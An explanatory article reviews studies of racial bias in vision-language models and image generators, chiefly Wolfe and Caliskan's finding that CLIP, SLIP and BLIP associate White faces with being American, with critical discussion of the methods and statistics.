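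Suppose, using invented figures, that an Asian woman's portrait has a cosine similarity of .27 with "a photo of a person" and .30 with "a photo of an Asian person", while a White man's has .26 with the neutral label and .25 with "a photo of a White person". Her portrait is closer to the neutral label than his is, but CLIP still matches her with the racial label and him with the neutral one. The White default in CLIP arises because the racial label scores lower than the neutral one for White faces, so it doesn't require those faces to be closer to "person" than other faces are.

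### Default people in image generators

An image generator does the reverse, since it has to produce a face for the word "person". *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) examines Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP text encoder for its prompts. Ghosh and Caliskan generated 50 images for "a front-facing photo of a person" and 50 for each of 135 prompts that added a gender, a continent or a country. They compared the sets by the average cosine similarity between the images' CLIP embeddings.

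The plain "person" images were most similar to images of people from Europe (.71) and North America (.68), and much less similar to those of people from Africa and Asia (about .4). The difference between men (.64) and women (.59) was small, while people of nonbinary gender scored .41. These scores were computed with CLIP, so they could reflect some of its own biases. Ghosh and Caliskan defend using CLIP by pointing out that Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP embeddings, but that doesn't remove the problem. They also inspected the images, which is better evidence, and found that the default people had light skin, as did the people in the most similar sets.

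A more recent audit, Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), used automated face analysis instead of CLIP to classify the people in generated images. It tested the versions of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 available in January 2026. Each model produced 400 images for each of four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic". The analysis classified more than 96% of the people as White for both models, but Gemini produced more women than men, while GPT produced more men.

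These results show that newer generators can also have a strong White default, but they don't show that it comes from CLIP or from the way captions mention race. A generator could draw mostly White people because its training pictures contained more of them. The developers may also have adjusted the models after training, and Balestri treated both models as black boxes. The two models produced opposite results for gender from the same prompts, which suggests that the default sex of "a person" depends more on the particular system than the default race does.

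## How the models link being American with being White

CLIP's default person is usually White. In the AIES study, Wolfe and Caliskan tested whether its default American is White too, using methods adapted from experiments with people. In *American = White?*, Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji (2005) ran six studies of how strongly people associate White, African and Asian Americans with the category "American". Their participants expressed a strong commitment to equality. But when 135 students were told to think of citizens who were born and lived in the United States, and to rate how American each group was from 1 to 7, they rated White Americans highest, Black Americans second and Asian Americans lowest, according to *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*.

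Devos and Banaji also used the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words when two categories share a response key. Faster sorting suggests that a person associates the two categories. Participants paired American symbols more easily with White faces than with Asian ones, and even more easily with the names of White Europeans than with those of African or Asian Americans. In two studies, participants openly rated a minority group as more American than White people, but implicitly associated White people more strongly with being American. Asian American participants also associated American with White, but African American participants didn't.

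This association may matter politically. *Cognitive underpinnings and ecological correlates of implicit bias* (2025) reports that an implicit stereotype of White people as American and Asian people as foreign predicted how US counties voted on 18 immigration-related ballot initiatives. But county figures can't show that the people with the stronger stereotype cast the anti-immigrant votes.

### Three models and 597 faces

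Wolfe and Caliskan compared CLIP with SLIP and BLIP, which also represent images and text as vectors in a shared space. SLIP adds an image-only task to CLIP's training, in which the model learns to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same picture. The version they tested was trained on 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr. BLIP also learns to produce text, so it can caption pictures and answer questions about them. It was trained on 129 million image-text pairs, 115 million of them from LAION-400M.

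The faces came from the Chicago Face Database (CFD), which also supplied the portraits for the hypodescent study. Its 597 volunteers wear the same grey T-shirt and face the camera against a white background, and Wolfe and Caliskan used only the pictures with neutral expressions. This removes most of the differences in clothing, setting and pose that complicate the FairFace results. The database's makers recruited all the volunteers in the United States. Some may not have been citizens, but there is no good reason for a model to treat any one group as foreign.

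### The embedding association test

An embedding association test (EAT) adapts the implicit association test to vectors. Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced it for word vectors in 2017. They found that the more women worked in an occupation, the closer its name lay to female words, with a correlation of .88. The method can therefore detect facts about society as well as prejudices.

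In the version for faces, X and Y are two groups of portraits, and A and B are two lists of words. Each face w gets a score for how much closer it lies to the words in A than to those in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size d compares the average scores of the two groups of faces:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s

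In an invented example, White faces have an average cosine of .212 with the words in A and .206 with those in B, while Asian faces average .209 and .206. The mean scores are the differences, .006 and .003. If the standard deviation is .006, d is .5, a medium effect by convention (.2 is small and .8 is large). A very small difference in cosine can therefore produce a medium effect size if the scores vary little within each group.

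For "we" and "they" words, CLIP's effect size (d) for White versus Asian faces was .46. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a random White face scores above a random Asian face about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With at least 108 faces in each group, the 95% interval for d is roughly .2 to .7.

### In-group words and American traits

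Devos and Banaji used "we", "our" and "ourselves" for the in-group and "they", "other" and "themselves" for the out-group. Wolfe and Caliskan extended each list to eight words, adding some that aren't pronouns, such as "familiar" and "here".

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested three traits participants in the 2005 research considered central to being American: patriotism, being born in the country, and treating all races equally. Each test compares how close two groups of faces are to a single phrase, such as "a photo of someone who is patriotic". In the table, a positive number means that the "we" words or the phrase are closer to White faces, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

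| Test | Model | White/Asian | White/Black | White/Latina/o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We" rather than "they" | CLIP | .46 | −.01 (n.s.) | .45 |
| | SLIP | .64 | .49 | −.49 |
| | BLIP | .51 | .34 | .65 |
| Patriotic | CLIP | .28 | .52 | .62 |
| | SLIP | .35 | 1.23 | .15 (n.s.) |
| | BLIP | .56 | .32 | .29 |
| Immigrant to America | CLIP | −1.19 | −.22 | −1.41 |
| | SLIP | −1.06 | .12 (n.s.) | −1.71 |
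| | BLIP | −1.03 | −1.50 | −1.38 |
| Treats all races equally | CLIP | −1.31 | −1.96 | −.37 |
| | SLIP | .84 | 1.05 | .05 (n.s.) |
| | BLIP | −.97 | −3.10 | −1.09 |

According to the paper's abstract, White people are more associated with in-group words than Asian, Black or Latina/o people are. All three models showed this difference between White and Asian faces, but CLIP showed none between White and Black faces, and SLIP associated the "we" words more with Latina/o faces than with White ones. The test is also only indirect evidence about nationality, because none of its words refers to America. In a photo caption, "us" probably means friends or family more often than the nation.

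The immigrant test gave large effects for Asian and Latina/o faces in every model. The abstract describes this as an association between White people and being born in America, but Wolfe and Caliskan tested the phrase "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America". Asian and Latina/o Americans are more likely than White Americans to be immigrants, so a model that had learned only population statistics would give a similar result. Using that statistic to judge whether a particular person is a foreigner would still be unfair.

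Wolfe and Caliskan relate the equal-treatment result to the finding that people see White Americans as less egalitarian, but SLIP showed the opposite pattern for Asian and Black faces. The phrase also contains the word "races", which caption writers may use mostly for pictures of people who are not White. Testing a phrase such as "someone who treats everyone fairly" would show whether that word produced the effect. Because the CFD's groups differ in size, Wolfe and Caliskan divided by the average spread within groups, whereas the original formula divides by the standard deviation of all the faces together. This makes BLIP's −3.10 look more extreme. For two equal groups, the original formula would give about −1.7.

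If treating people equally is a core American trait, White faces come out as less American in that respect in the CLIP and BLIP results. The trait tests therefore show more clearly that the models' associations resemble people's stereotypes of each group than that the models generally link White with American.

### Faces for each state

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested the phrase "a photo of someone who lives in" with each state and the District of Columbia. They drew 108 faces from each racial or ethnic group, ranked all 432 by similarity to the phrase, and counted how many of the top 108 belonged to each group. They averaged the counts over 1,000 random draws.

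CLIP's counts closely followed the 2019 census figures. Across states, the correlation was .90 for Black, .84 for White, .81 for Latina/o and .75 for Asian people. For all four groups combined, R² (the share of variation the two sets of figures have in common) was .74 for CLIP, .54 for BLIP and .34 for SLIP. Wolfe and Caliskan link this order to the amount of training data, although the models also differ in their data sources and training methods.

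The models returned a higher share of Black and Asian faces than in the census, and a lower share of White ones. Wolfe and Caliskan infer that attitudes to identity affected the results, but the makeup of the image pool is a simpler explanation. Each group made up a quarter of the pool, so a phrase with no racial associations would return about 25% from each, well above the Black or Asian share of the population in most states.

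They then compared the models' counts with the average implicit racial bias of White residents in each state, measured by eight years of online tests. The correlation with this bias was .64 for the number of Black faces in CLIP, .69 for the number in BLIP, and .60 for the Black share of the population. Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that White people's bias is stronger where they feel less secure as the typical residents of a state, and that the models' associations reflect this better than census figures do.

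With only 51 data points, these correlations are too imprecise to rank. Their 95% intervals are about .44 to .78 for CLIP, .51 to .81 for BLIP and .39 to .75 for the census. The overlap alone doesn't show whether the correlations differ, because all three use the same bias scores. Williams's test, which accounts for this, doesn't show that either model predicts bias better than population does (p is about .4 for CLIP against the census and .3 for BLIP against the census).

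### Questions and captions

BLIP's answers are more direct evidence, because the question names the nationality. BLIP answered yes to "Is this person an American?" for 96.7% of White faces, 68.5% of Black faces, 61.1% of Latina/o faces and 2.8% of Asian faces. It answered yes or no every time, although it can produce answers such as "I don't know", which would have been the sensible response to a portrait.

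Wolfe and Caliskan also asked BLIP, "What state does this person live in?" For White faces, it always named a US state, usually New York (65.0%) or Ohio (29.0%). For Asian faces, it answered "China" 53.2% of the time and "California" 33.9%. BLIP must have placed at least 31% of the Asian volunteers in California while answering that they were not American. It also placed more than 90% of the Latina/o volunteers in California or New York but called only 61.1% of the group American. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that being American means more in BLIP than living in the United States. They asked each question in only one form, so the percentages might change with the wording, but the gap between White and Asian faces is very large.

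BLIP's captions resemble the "person" default in CLIP. Wolfe and Caliskan generated captions at five settings of a parameter that controls how freely the model chooses less likely words. Across these settings, BLIP mentioned race for 12.8% to 36.7% of Asian faces and 2.0% to 18.3% of Black faces. It never mentioned race for White faces, and did so for Latina/o faces only when it labeled the person Asian or Black. When BLIP named a Black person's race, it used "African American" 92.9% of the time, but it always wrote "Asian" rather than "Asian American". The captions show that BLIP names some races and omits others in ordinary text, and this evidence doesn't rely on near ties between cosine similarities.

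### Making a face "American"

The last test used VQGAN-CLIP, a generator that alters a picture step by step to increase its CLIP similarity to a prompt. Wolfe and Caliskan ran it on each portrait with the prompt "an American person" and measured the brightness of a small patch of forehead.

The average brightness for Black volunteers rose by 35% over the first 80 steps, from 134.84 to 181.89. The largest rises for the other groups were 20.4% for Latina/o, 15.7% for White and 13% for Asian volunteers. After that, the generator began to add American flags and bald eagles. Flags or long blonde hair often covered the forehead after step 100, so the later measurements are weak evidence about skin.

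Wolfe and Caliskan didn't run a neutral prompt such as "a person", so it's unknown how much of the lightening came from the word "American". A neutral prompt might also have lightened the faces, since Stable Diffusion's default "person" has light skin. The generator had learned from paintings and may have shifted every portrait towards a typical brightness, which would change the darkest pictures most. It also lightened White faces more than Asian ones, which a simple shift towards White skin doesn't explain.

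When Wolfe and Caliskan gave the generator the prompt without a portrait, it often produced flags, eagles or the word "American". The people who appeared were White and mostly blonde, but the pictures were too inconsistent for Wolfe and Caliskan to draw a numerical conclusion.

### From embeddings to tasks

Wolfe and Caliskan argue that bias in the embeddings affects what the models do in practical tasks. They tested both embeddings and answers to questions only in BLIP, and the two sets of results don't match well. On the immigrant test, Asian faces differed less from White faces (1.03) than Latina/o faces (1.38) or Black faces (1.50), yet Asian faces were the ones that BLIP almost never called American. Latina/o faces differed most from White faces on the test of "we" and "they" words, and Asian faces differed most only on the patriotism test. Wolfe and Caliskan used separate versions of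 BLIP for embeddings, captions and questions, so training for each task may have changed the associations.

To examine where the embedding bias comes from, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) later ran 26 EATs on 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. The tests measured associations with pleasantness, not nationality. The choice of training data predicted the effect sizes best, while model size, architecture and the amount of data had no significant effect. Effect sizes were .35 higher for models trained on OpenAI's data than for models trained on the CC12M dataset, and .61 higher than CC12M for models whose data another neural network had filtered for quality. In tests that matched faces with words, as the "we" and "they" test does, the average race result was the opposite of the usual human bias.

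The "downstream performance" in that title means accuracy at classifying and retrieving images, so the study doesn't show whether embedding bias causes bias in tasks. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, address the link more directly. In one experiment, they measured how much closer each CFD face was to 25 positive words than to 25 negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 closest matches from about 20,000 words and calculated how positive those words were. Across 114 such analyses, the average correlation between the two kinds of measure was .83.

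That is a strong relationship, but both measures come from the same cosine similarities, so some agreement is almost guaranteed. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully establish causality. They also cite earlier studies that found weak or inconsistent links once models had received further training for a task. One of these studies found that reducing bias in language models before that training did little to reduce discriminatory results afterwards. BLIP's question answering also involves additional training, so the retrieval result may not apply to it. A better test would remove the association between White and American from BLIP's embeddings and ask the same questions again.

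### National identity in newer models

In *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) matched FairFace photographs with phrases such as "A person from China". BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP, matched 67% of White faces with the United States and 80% of Black faces with the Democratic Republic of Congo. The United States was among the ten options for both groups, so the contrast agrees with the 2022 findings. The experiment can't show whether BLIP-2 would link Asian, Latino or Middle Eastern faces with the United States, because it was not an option for those groups.

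The country BLIP-2 matches most often with White faces also changes with the wording of the phrase. It was Ukraine (54%) when the phrase included "a smart person from" and the United States (also 54%) when it included "a criminal person from". FairFace doesn't give people's nationalities, so these matches show associations but can't be scored as right or wrong. The CFD volunteers, by contrast, were all in the United States.

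*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides a better counterpart to the state test, because a generator isn't restricted to a balanced pool of faces. The researchers prompted three generators for "a person from" each of 50 places in the United States, with 100 images per place, and compared the results with census data. They ran similar tests with occupations and surnames. Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White people more than the other two models and had the largest disparity for Black people on the place and surname prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from the census overall, but produced the widest range of skin tones. An AI model classified the race of the people in the images, so its errors could affect these comparisons.

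These studies don't isolate the effect of the word "American". The design of *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) comes closer, because 27 image generators received prompts with "American", with one of 13 other demographic terms, or with no such term. Comparing the race of the people in the "American" pictures and in the pictures made without a demographic term would supply the control that the VQGAN-CLIP experiment lacked.

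### What the researchers recommend

Wolfe and Caliskan warn that AI-generated content in which the typical American is White could strengthen the same bias in people. They recommend examining public training datasets and testing multilingual models for similar national defaults. Caliskan has also written policy articles for the Brookings Institution, including one with Ryan Steed in 2022 whose title describes visual AI systems as "inevitably biased" and mentions managing the risks.

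Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, including Caliskan, caution against using biased models in hiring, healthcare and law enforcement. They call for audits that cover more languages, cultures and social groups, and for developers to be open about how they select training data. Their results support the call for openness, since the choice of training data predicted bias better than anything else they measured. The case of BLIP suggests that audits should test a model's answers and captions as well as its embeddings.

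Wolfe and Caliskan also suggest replacing names in captions with the word "person", as the creators of CC12M did, and suspect that this partly explains the lower bias of models trained on that dataset. The benefit for national identity is uncertain, because removing names would hide some clues to ethnicity but leave the word "American" attached to the same faces.
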